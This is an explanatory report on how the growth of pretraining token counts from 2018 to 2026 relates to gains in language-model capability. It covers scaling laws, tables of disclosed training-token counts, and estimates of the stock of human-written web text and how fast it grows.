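# Growth in pretraining token counts as a driver of language model capability gains

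## Tokens, loss and what a halt in text supply would mean

A large language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Leading models trained on a few hundred billion pieces of text in 2020 and on tens of trillions by 2025. They also became far more capable in those years. It is hard to tell from these two trends alone whether the extra text caused the improvement, because developers were also building larger models, buying more computing power and changing their methods.

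### Tokens, parameters and compute

Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, usually words or parts of words. Before training begins, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ, so token counts are only roughly comparable between models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports that its new tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for the Llama 2 tokenizer, so the same English text takes about a fifth fewer tokens in the newer model.

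Training adjusts the model's parameters (N), the numbers that determine how the model turns the preceding text into probabilities. Training compares the model's predictions with the tokens that followed and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters.

Training tokens (D) are all the tokens a run processes, including repeats. Unique tokens (U) are the tokens in the dataset, counted once no matter how many times the run passes over them. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so R epochs give D = RU. For example, four epochs over a dataset of 100 billion tokens give 400 billion training tokens and 100 billion unique tokens.

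*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, lists five sources of training text that together hold about 500 billion tokens. The training run processed 300 billion. OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better, so the run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. The published figures imply that roughly 240 billion of the tokens processed were distinct and the rest were repeats. The dataset was drawn from a larger stock, meaning all the existing text that someone could collect. For the web portion, OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering.

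Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard model it is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the six by counting operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. For the largest Llama 3 model, 6ND is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them N counts only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also follows this convention.

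A given compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest prediction error. To find it, Meta trained models of many sizes at budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, noted which size did best at each budget, and extrapolated. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The model Meta then built was close to this, with about 39 training tokens per parameter. Meta also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Training past the compute-optimal ratio is called overtraining. Developers usually do it to get a small model that is cheap to run, even where a larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower prediction error with the same training compute.

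### Loss and benchmark scores

The standard measure of pretraining is loss, the average error in predicting text held out of training. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one in eight gives an error of ln 8, about 2.08 nats, or 3 bits with logarithms to base 2. Lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is not fully predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute.

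Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, since a long token is harder to guess than a short one. Researchers therefore often convert it to bits per byte, a byte being the unit in which computers store text (one letter of English takes one byte). *Parameter Golf* (2026), on a competition in building compact language models, gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (nats per token) ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

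The paper's examples are a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,024, which averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and one with a vocabulary of 8,192, which averages about 3.7. If two models, one using each tokenizer, both had a loss of 2.0 nats per token, the first would score 1.20 bits per byte and the second 0.78. The second model would predict the text much better despite having the same per-token loss.

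Bits per byte corrects imperfectly for differences between tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) scored untrained models that give every token equal probability. A neutral measure would rank these models equally, because they have learned nothing. Bits per byte favoured some vocabulary sizes over others, and a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text. Loss comparisons are therefore safest between models that share a tokenizer. Experimenters can arrange this, but anyone comparing released models is limited to the tokenizers those models already use.

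Benchmarks, a second measure, are fixed sets of exam questions, programming problems or other tasks with scored answers. They are closer than loss to what people mean by capability. Benchmark scores tend to improve as loss falls, but not always, partly because of how scoring works. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the loss from giving one of the listed options at all, the loss from choosing the right one, and the loss from spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the choice, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting the form of an answer without getting more questions right.

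Benchmark scores are also noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to the next, especially in small models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines existing data on how task performance relates to pretraining loss and finds a close fit to the expected linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares groups of models that differ in a single pretraining setting. In some groups, a model with lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks than one with higher loss after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

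The link between loss and task performance depends on the training text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to plot loss on general text against loss on the answers to test questions. Changing the model's size or design hardly moved the curve, changing the tokenizer moved it only a little, and changing the pretraining corpus moved it substantially. Two models trained on different corpora can therefore predict general text equally well and still differ on tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, runs using several strategies for expanding a dataset all fell on one curve linking loss to task results. The two findings are compatible if expanding a dataset changes what a model learns less than replacing it does, but neither paper settles that. Loss is a reasonable measure when the source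 of the text stays the same, but comparisons between corpora need benchmarks as well.

A released model's score also reflects post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (where the developer rewards good outputs). A rise in scores between two releases therefore cannot be attributed entirely to pretraining text.

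### Compute-equivalent gain

A six-point gain on an exam and a 0.05 drop in loss are measured on different scales. To put improvements on a common scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express them as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an improvement made some other way. They devised the measure for techniques applied after pretraining, but it works equally well for a change of dataset.

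Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²¹ FLOP and it scores 50% on a test. With a better dataset and the same compute, it scores 56%. Reaching 56% with the old dataset would have taken 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the better dataset has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The research group Epoch AI multiplies such gains by the compute used to get "effective compute", here 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. It counts both better data and better algorithms as "software progress". Published estimates of "algorithmic progress" may therefore include a good deal of progress in data.

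The factor depends on the test used to measure it. A change worth a factor of 3 on a science exam might be worth 1.2 on a test of grammar, and Davidson and colleagues warn against assuming that a gain on one benchmark equals the same multiple of compute in general. The factor also depends on the scale and the point of comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat it as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A change worth a factor of 3 at 10²¹ FLOP may be worth more or less at 10²⁴.

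The calculation also assumes that the old setup could have reached the new score with more compute. If the old setup has run out of text, it may be unable to reach that score with any amount of compute, in which case the gain has no finite value.

### Why more text also means more compute

Since C is about 6ND, doubling the training tokens at a fixed model size doubles the compute. If the longer run ends with a lower loss, one can credit either the extra text or the extra compute. Holding compute constant does not isolate the effect of the text, because the model then has to shrink. The table shows the options for a model with 1 billion parameters.

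| Run | Parameters (N) | Unique tokens (U) | Epochs (R) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset, one pass | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Double dataset, one pass | 1 billion | 40 billion | 1 | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Small dataset, two passes | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2 | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Double dataset, half-size model | 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 1 | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

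If the supply of new text stops, developers can still train models on old text more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compare each training run that repeats data with two others. One makes a single pass over the same dataset, which shows how much further training on old text adds. The other uses the same model and the same compute but only new text, which shows how much is lost by repeating text instead. In the table, this second comparison is between two passes over the small dataset and one pass over a dataset twice its size, so only the number of unique tokens differs.

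The result can be put as the value of a repeated token, the fraction of a fresh token that one repeated token is worth, measured by its effect on loss. If two passes over 20 billion tokens gave the same loss as one pass over 36 billion fresh ones, the 20 billion repeats would have done the work of 16 billion fresh tokens, and each would be worth 0.8. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

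Such clean contrasts are rare among past models. Between Llama 2 and the largest Llama 3, Meta raised training tokens from 1.8 trillion to 15.6 trillion, a factor of almost nine. The model also grew, so compute rose almost fifty-fold. Meta changed the tokenizer and improved its filtering too, so comparing the two models' scores can't isolate the effect of the added tokens.

### Three questions about a halt in text supply

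The question "What if the supply of text had stopped growing?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ widely. GPT-3, with its dataset of about half a trillion tokens, is a convenient starting point.

If people had stopped writing new text in 2020, developers could still have collected web pages and books that OpenAI had left out, and filtered the old material better. They would have lacked text about later events and code for later software, but would have run short of text in general only as their datasets approached the size of the stock of existing text. The relevant evidence is the size and growth of that stock compared with what developers used. How they selected text also matters. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares public training corpora from 2019 to 2025 and observes that most are subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Picking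 a better subset requires no new writing, though the archive kept growing in those years.

In a much harsher case, datasets would have stayed at their 2020 size, leaving developers with half a trillion unique tokens for every later model. With one pass over the data, they could have used extra compute only to train models with more parameters. A model the size of the largest Llama 3 would have had little more than one token per parameter instead of 39. Scaling laws provide the most direct evidence on this case because they have a separate term for data, which can be held constant while model size grows. Statistical comparisons of released models also help, but tokens and compute rose together, so their effects are harder to separate. The outcome also depends on whether the dataset's size or its content is fixed. A developer limited to half a trillion tokens could still replace poor pages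 with good ones, and experiments that compare corpora at equal compute measure how much that improves a model.

If the datasets had stayed fixed, however, developers would almost certainly have adapted. They could have repeated the text, and about 31 epochs over GPT-3's dataset would match the 15.6 trillion training tokens of Llama 3. They could also have changed the training recipe to get more from each pass, or had models write additional text. Since adapting is optional, they would have lost no more progress than in the case without adaptation, and a calculation that ignores repetition will overstate the loss from a real shortage.

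Experiments on repeated text bear directly on what a halt in text supply would mean. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained once on 178 billion tokens with one trained four times on 44 billion. Experiments that fix the text and let compute grow go further, because researchers can also change the model and the training recipe.

A frozen dataset is the hypothetical case in which developers never get more unique human-written tokens than they had at a given date. Experiments with synthetic text, which a model has written or rewritten, are relevant to this case only if that model learned solely from the frozen dataset. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher learned from trillions of tokens outside the dataset, its outputs pass on some of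 what it learned from them, and the student's dataset is no longer effectively fixed.

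## How many tokens language models have been trained on, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-1, released in June 2018, on about a billion words of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, which appears to be the most any developer has disclosed for a text-only model. Both figures come from Epoch AI, whose table of notable language models covers 2010 to August 2025.

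Developers' own technical reports are better evidence, since only the developer knows what a training run processed. Recent reports that give a count include Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the Institute of Foundation Models describes six models from November 2026. The largest models in all four are mixture-of-experts designs, so the table below divides tokens first by active parameters, the ones that count towards compute, and then by total parameters. The parameter counts for DeepSeek-V3 come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which gives them for R1, a model DeepSeek built on V3.

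| Model | Date | Parameters (active, if fewer) | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Source of token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | 11 billion unique | 7 (unique) | 7 (unique) | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 | OpenAI's GPT-3 paper |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | Epoch AI |
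| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 22 | Epoch AI, corrected |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 | 29 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | Meta's Llama 3 report |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 15 trillion | 410 | 22 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 150 | Epoch AI |
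| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | 23 trillion | 720 | 65 | *GLM-5* |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 38 | *GLM-5* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon, largest | Nov 2026 | 376 billion (23.6 billion) | 17 trillion | 720 | 45 | *K2-Horizon* |
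| K2-Horizon 32B | Nov 2026 | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 | 680 | *K2-Horizon* |

The GPT-2 row gives the size of the dataset, but the training run processed far more tokens. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing that by 6N, where N is the number of parameters, gives about 210 billion tokens, so if the compute figure is right, OpenAI went through GPT-2's small dataset well over ten times. The same calculation gives 1.4 trillion tokens for LLaMA-65B, while Epoch lists 1.3 trillion. For Llama 2, Epoch lists 2.0 trillion and Meta's later Llama 3 report gives 1.8 trillion. Differences this small hardly affect a trend in which token counts rose a hundredfold.

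The count for the largest K2-Horizon model includes 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, a late phase that still trains the model to predict the next token but uses more carefully chosen text. The 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5 also include mid-training, and its main pretraining corpus was 27 trillion tokens. The 22 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model include only pretraining.

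### Why published growth rates differ

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7x a year. An earlier Epoch estimate was 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.7x, and some sources give 2.5x. Over five years, a dataset would grow 14-fold at 1.7x a year and almost 700-fold at 3.7x.

Estimates differ mostly because they cover different models and years. The 1.7x estimate comes from a trend line through 79 language systems from 1990 to 2022, so it averages decades of slow growth with the faster growth that seems to have begun around 2014. It also leaves out the later jump from about one trillion tokens to more than ten trillion.

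The 3.7x estimate uses newer data. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the roughly 200 dataset sizes in Epoch's table rises by about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.6x, which suggests that the published figure covers the whole period since 2010. But many of the entries before 2020 are academic models trained on standard test corpora of one or two million words, and such entries become rare later. The average therefore rises partly because the biggest datasets grew and partly because the smallest ones dropped out of the sample. At the top of the range, growth was only 2.2x a year, from 1 trillion tokens for Google's mT5, the largest dataset in the table for 2020, to 36 trillion for Qwen3 four and a half years later.

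The leading models matter more than the average entry for explaining what drove capability, so the next table gives growth rates between pairs of them.

| From | To | Total rise | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1-405B | 52x | 4.2 | 2.6x |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Qwen3-235B | 2.3x | 0.8 | 3.0x |
| Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1x | just under 2 | about 1.5x |
| Llama 3.1-405B | K2-Horizon 32B | 1.4x | 2.3 | 1.2x |
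| Llama 3.1-405B | K2-Horizon, largest | 1.1x | 2.3 | 1.04x |

The rate from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 is close to the 2.5x figure and is the best single number for the leading models between 2020 and 2024. However, the rate depends heavily on which two models are compared. Growth after Llama 3.1 looks faster than before when measured to Qwen3, but slower when measured to any later model.

Estimates also differ in what they count. The earlier Epoch estimate counted unique words, not tokens processed, and took a trillion English tokens to be about 750 billion words. That conversion probably explains why the current table lists GPT-3 at 370 billion, although OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3's dataset had 500 billion tokens, or about 375 billion words, so the entry would be the size of the whole dataset in words, including text not used in training. The table does not apply the conversion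 consistently. It lists Llama 2-7B at 1.5 trillion and Llama 2-70B at 2.0 trillion, though the compute figures imply about 2 trillion tokens for both.

Mixing words with tokens shifts an entry by a quarter, but mixing unique with processed tokens can cause a much larger error. Growth from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 is 3.8x a year if the calculation starts from GPT-2's 11 billion unique tokens, but 2.2x if it starts from the 210 billion tokens that the GPT-2 run seems to have processed.

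### Have token counts levelled off?

The largest disclosed token count for a text-only model is still the 36 trillion of Qwen3, released in April 2025. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Scout, released the same month, gives about 40 trillion, but that total includes images as well as text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 32 trillion, and GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion. If the maximum had kept growing 2.6x a year after Qwen3, it would have reached about 150 trillion in a year and a half.

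Many other models from 2026 used far fewer tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026) reports 17 trillion for a 400-billion-parameter model, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a 314-billion-parameter one. The stages in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) add up to about 8.2 trillion. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026) describes two models built for Japan, each trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

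These smaller counts are weak evidence of a ceiling. More organisations now train large models from scratch, and many of them have modest budgets. Sirovatka and colleagues, for instance, mention the limited time and compute they had for their project. The average over all new models could therefore fall even while the leading developers kept training on more text.

Following one developer over time avoids this problem, and the GLM series has a fairly long record. Epoch lists 400 billion tokens for GLM-130B in August 2022, and *ChatGLM* (2024) describes a corpus of around 10 trillion by June 2024. The release page for *GLM-5* gives 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Annual growth slowed from 5.6x to 2.1x and then to 1.5x. The last rate is rough because it covers only half a year, but the slowdown is too large to be due to rounding.

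DeepSeek's token count more than doubled from V3 to V4, in at most about a year and a half. Alibaba's grew even faster up to 2025, from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B in November 2023 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 seventeen months later. So individual developers were still adding text, and the largest count did not rise partly because DeepSeek and Zhipu were catching up to a level Alibaba had already reached.

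A bigger difficulty is that the models with disclosed counts used less compute than the largest training runs. By the 6ND formula, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5, and 2.4 × 10²⁴ for the largest K2-Horizon model. Llama 3.1-405B had already used 3.8 × 10²⁵ in 2024. The developers of the three newer models got much of their improvement without larger training runs. Under a fixed compute budget, training on more tokens means using fewer active parameters, so a developer has a reason to stop adding tokens even when more text is available.

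Training compute for frontier language models has meanwhile grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Starting from Llama 3.1-405B, two years of growth at that rate would bring a training run to about 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, or a hundred times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a developer had split that growth evenly between parameters and tokens, the run would have processed almost 80 trillion tokens.

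That number is only an illustration. Some of the extra compute may have gone into later stages of training, since Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Developers could also have used more of the compute to train models with more parameters. Still, the largest undisclosed runs quite possibly used well over 36 trillion tokens. The levelling-off appears in disclosed counts, most of them from open-weight models (models that anyone can download), so it isn't evidence that the leading companies had stopped adding text.

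### Tokens per parameter

Between 2020 and early 2022, developers mostly made models larger without training them on more text. Epoch lists DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, at 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. It lists Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter. DeepMind then reversed the pattern with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on almost five times as many tokens, using slightly less compute.

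The rise since then is easiest to see among dense models (those that use every parameter on every token) of about the same size. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter in 2022, and Llama 2-70B on 29 in 2023. Llama 3-70B reached about 210 in April 2024, with 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 250 five months later, with 18 trillion. The ratio rose about twelvefold in two and a half years while model size hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from more training text, and much of the added compute in this size class went into processing it.

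Developers have overtrained smaller models much further. The K2-Horizon model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on the same 22 trillion tokens as the 32-billion-parameter version, which comes to about 5,800 tokens per parameter for the smaller model. Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Nano, which has 1 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, or 10,000 per active parameter.

For the largest models, the trend in tokens per parameter depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter. The large mixture-of-experts models that followed were trained on 410 to 1,600 tokens per active parameter, but most had between 16 and 65 per total parameter, not far from Chinchilla and Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 21 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio.

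Much of that jump comes from a change in model design. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on slightly fewer tokens than Llama 3.1-405B, but its ratio of tokens to active parameters is ten times higher because it uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. A plot of tokens per active parameter from 2020 to 2026 would therefore show a steep rise at the end of 2024 that was not caused by extra training text.

Since mid-2025 there has been little trend in the ratio of tokens to active parameters either. GLM-4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the two K2-Horizon models in the table all have between 670 and 720 tokens per active parameter. This may be a coincidence, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3 fall well outside that range, but Zhipu did raise both tokens and active parameters by about a quarter between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. Total parameters more than doubled, so the number of tokens per total parameter fell from 65 to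 38.

### Undisclosed models and inconsistent counts

The most capable models are largely missing from the record. Epoch AI's table contains no Anthropic model, no Google model after PaLM 2 in May 2023, and only three OpenAI models after 2022. One of these is GPT-4, whose entry of 4.9 trillion must be an estimate because OpenAI published no count. Liu and colleagues point out that developers keep the full development process private for many state-of-the-art models. Open-weight releases often omit details about their data too. The model summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion active parameters, and the number of layers and experts, but no token count. A year earlier, the company stated Kimi K2's token count in the opening lines of its report.

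The other two OpenAI entries are gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models released on the same day in August 2025. Epoch lists the larger at 150 trillion tokens, four times as many as Qwen3, and the smaller at 23 trillion. Dividing the compute listed for the larger model by six times its token count gives 5.4 billion parameters, which is about the number the model activates for each token. Epoch therefore seems to have calculated the 150 trillion from an estimate of compute. If much of that compute went into reinforcement learning, the pretraining count would be far lower. Both tables above leave out gpt-oss-120b because its token count is too uncertain to use in calculating a growth rate.

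Even disclosed token counts measure slightly different things. Liu and colleagues aimed for a corpus of about 20 trillion tokens for their first phase, using Llama 3's 15 trillion as a reference, but processed only 6.3 trillion in that phase before switching to a newer corpus. The first stage of the A.X K2 run similarly ended at 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion planned tokens. A headline figure could be the corpus size, the planned token count or the number of tokens processed, and readers often have to check an appendix to find out which.

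Few reports give the number of unique tokens, the count that matters for a frozen dataset. *GLM-5* comes closest among the recent ones, reporting 28% more unique code tokens after the removal of near-duplicates. This is similar to the 24% rise in the model's total token count, but it covers only one kind of text, and the developers do not say how often the run repeated any of it. A large share of the 22 trillion tokens behind four of the K2-Horizon models is also synthetic, drawn from about 10 trillion tokens that the developers generated. Growth in D since 2024 is therefore an upper bound, and perhaps a loose one, on growth in the human-written text behind these models.

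Tokenizers add a smaller error. Sirovatka and colleagues ran five recent tokenizers on the same samples of text. On English web pages, the averages ranged from 4.64 bytes per token for Qwen3 to 4.84 for Trinity, a gap of about 4%. The gap is wider for languages with less weight in a tokenizer's training. On Korean, Llama 3's tokenizer averaged 1.68 characters per token and Trinity's averaged 1.26, so the same text counts as a third more tokens for Trinity. The team also tried letting a token span several words, which cut the number of tokens in English text by about 29%. They did not adopt this method, because it did not improve the model's performance.

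## How much human text exists and how fast it grows

The largest disclosed training runs process 30 to 36 trillion tokens. Whether developers could have reached that size without any new writing depends on how much text good enough to train on was already online. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), by researchers affiliated with Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. The figures below come from their 2024 revision.

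### From web pages to tokens

Nobody has a full list of the world's web pages, so the researchers used Google's index as a stand-in. They chose 100 words, from very common to rare, and measured how often each occurs in a large sample of cleaned web text. They then searched Google for each word and recorded the number of results. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages. Google's result counts are also unreliable, since its programming interface returned numbers about twice as high as its ordinary search page.

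An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values for page count and tokens per page gives a raw estimate of roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because it comes from a simulation over the whole range of each quantity.

| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
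| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw tokens on the indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | not given | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeating the text | not given | at most 5 times |
| Effective stock | about 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The quality adjustment is based on other groups' filtering experiments. In one, models did best when the researchers kept only about 10% of the crawl. Another group discarded much less, and its models still outperformed those trained on hand-picked collections of books and articles. Villalobos and colleagues judged from such results that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in performance.

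The repetition adjustment is based on earlier experiments, which suggested that training for several epochs could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. The adjustment caps this gain at 5 times, since reaching 15 would take a very inefficient number of epochs.

In a summary of the reworked paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. This number includes repeats, so it is comparable with training tokens (D). The stock of unique tokens (U) is smaller, at about 100 trillion if a fifth of the 510 trillion raw tokens are usable.

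Not all of that text is easy to obtain. The researchers estimate that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion raw tokens, which would leave 13 to 52 trillion after filtering. Developers who wanted more would have to crawl the web themselves or license text. The researchers estimate that the whole internet, including social media and private messages, holds 3,100 trillion tokens of text. They doubt that developers will use much of the private part, because privacy law restricts its use and it is split among rival companies. They estimate that using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

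### The forecast of full use

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. The researchers then raised the estimate about fivefold on evidence that well-filtered web pages can be as good as curated sources, and by another factor of two to five to allow for repeated training on the same text. The forecast changed because researchers revised their view of which text counts, not because people had written that much more in two years, and it could change again for the same reason.

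Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by taking 10 trillion tokens as the size of the largest datasets in 2024 and extending the historical growth rate of 2.4x a year. They averaged this with a second projection, which derives dataset size from growth in compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. In the median projection, demand reaches the supply of human text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining moves the date to 2027 if developers use five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times as many.

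Disclosed token counts have fallen behind this projection. Growth of 2.4x a year from 10 trillion in mid-2024 would have brought the largest datasets to almost 90 trillion tokens by late 2026, but the highest disclosed count for a text-only model is Qwen3's 36 trillion. That is 12% of the estimated effective stock of 300 trillion. If growth resumed now at 2.4x a year, the largest disclosed dataset would match that stock in 2029. At 1.5x a year, the pace between Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would do so in early 2032.

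Undisclosed runs could be much closer to the limit. The rough figure of 80 trillion tokens for a frontier run in 2026, derived earlier from compute growth, is about a quarter of the central estimate but most of the interval's lower bound of 100 trillion. So the early end of the forecast is not clearly wrong, though no published token count supports it.

After using all the available human text, developers could still make progress by training models with more parameters on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited data, after which the gains would level off.

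### The stock and its yearly growth

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that web data grows 1.03x a year while the compute spent on pretraining grows 4x. Its source for the data figure is the paper by Villalobos and colleagues, which estimates that the total amount of text grows 0% to 10% a year. That paper doesn't give 3% as the growth rate of the web, but it gives 2% to 4% a year for growth in both the amount of text on an average page and the number of internet users.

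The growth estimate is a range because the evidence conflicts. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. Estimates of how many web links break each year run from 2% to 16%, so a lot of new writing could be replacing lost pages without the index growing. Internet traffic grew 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching rather than writing. Nobody has measured the growth rate, so the 3% figure is a reasonable guess from within the range.

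Training datasets grew mainly because developers collected more of the text that already existed, so it matters little to the history of language models which growth rate is right. Over five years, the stock of text would grow by 16% at 3% a year and by 61% at 10%, whereas the number of training tokens rose 120-fold between GPT-3 and Qwen3. The 2024 estimate implies that the indexed web already held 350 to 450 trillion raw tokens in 2020, of which perhaps 35 to 180 trillion were usable. Even the low end of the usable range is close to Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, some of which may be repeats.

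This argument has two weak points. If the indexed web is at the bottom of its estimated size range, there could have been as little as 9 trillion tokens of usable text in 2020, and training would have been affected by 2024 if people had stopped writing. Also, not all the text online in 2020 had been archived, and some of it has since disappeared.

The text written each year adds little to the existing stock, but it is not small compared with a training dataset. At 3% annual growth, the stock gains about 15 trillion raw tokens a year, of which around 3 trillion are usable. Five years of growth at that rate would fill a large part of a 2025 training corpus. Recent text may well make up much of what developers now train on, but they could have used older text instead.

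Language models also now write or edit some of the new text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' known error rates. By the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025.

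At that rate, the share of pages without such text falls from 84% to 76% in a year. The number of purely human pages would then stay about level if the total number of pages grew by 10%, and fall by about 7% if the total grew by 3%. The number of purely human pages may therefore already have stopped growing.

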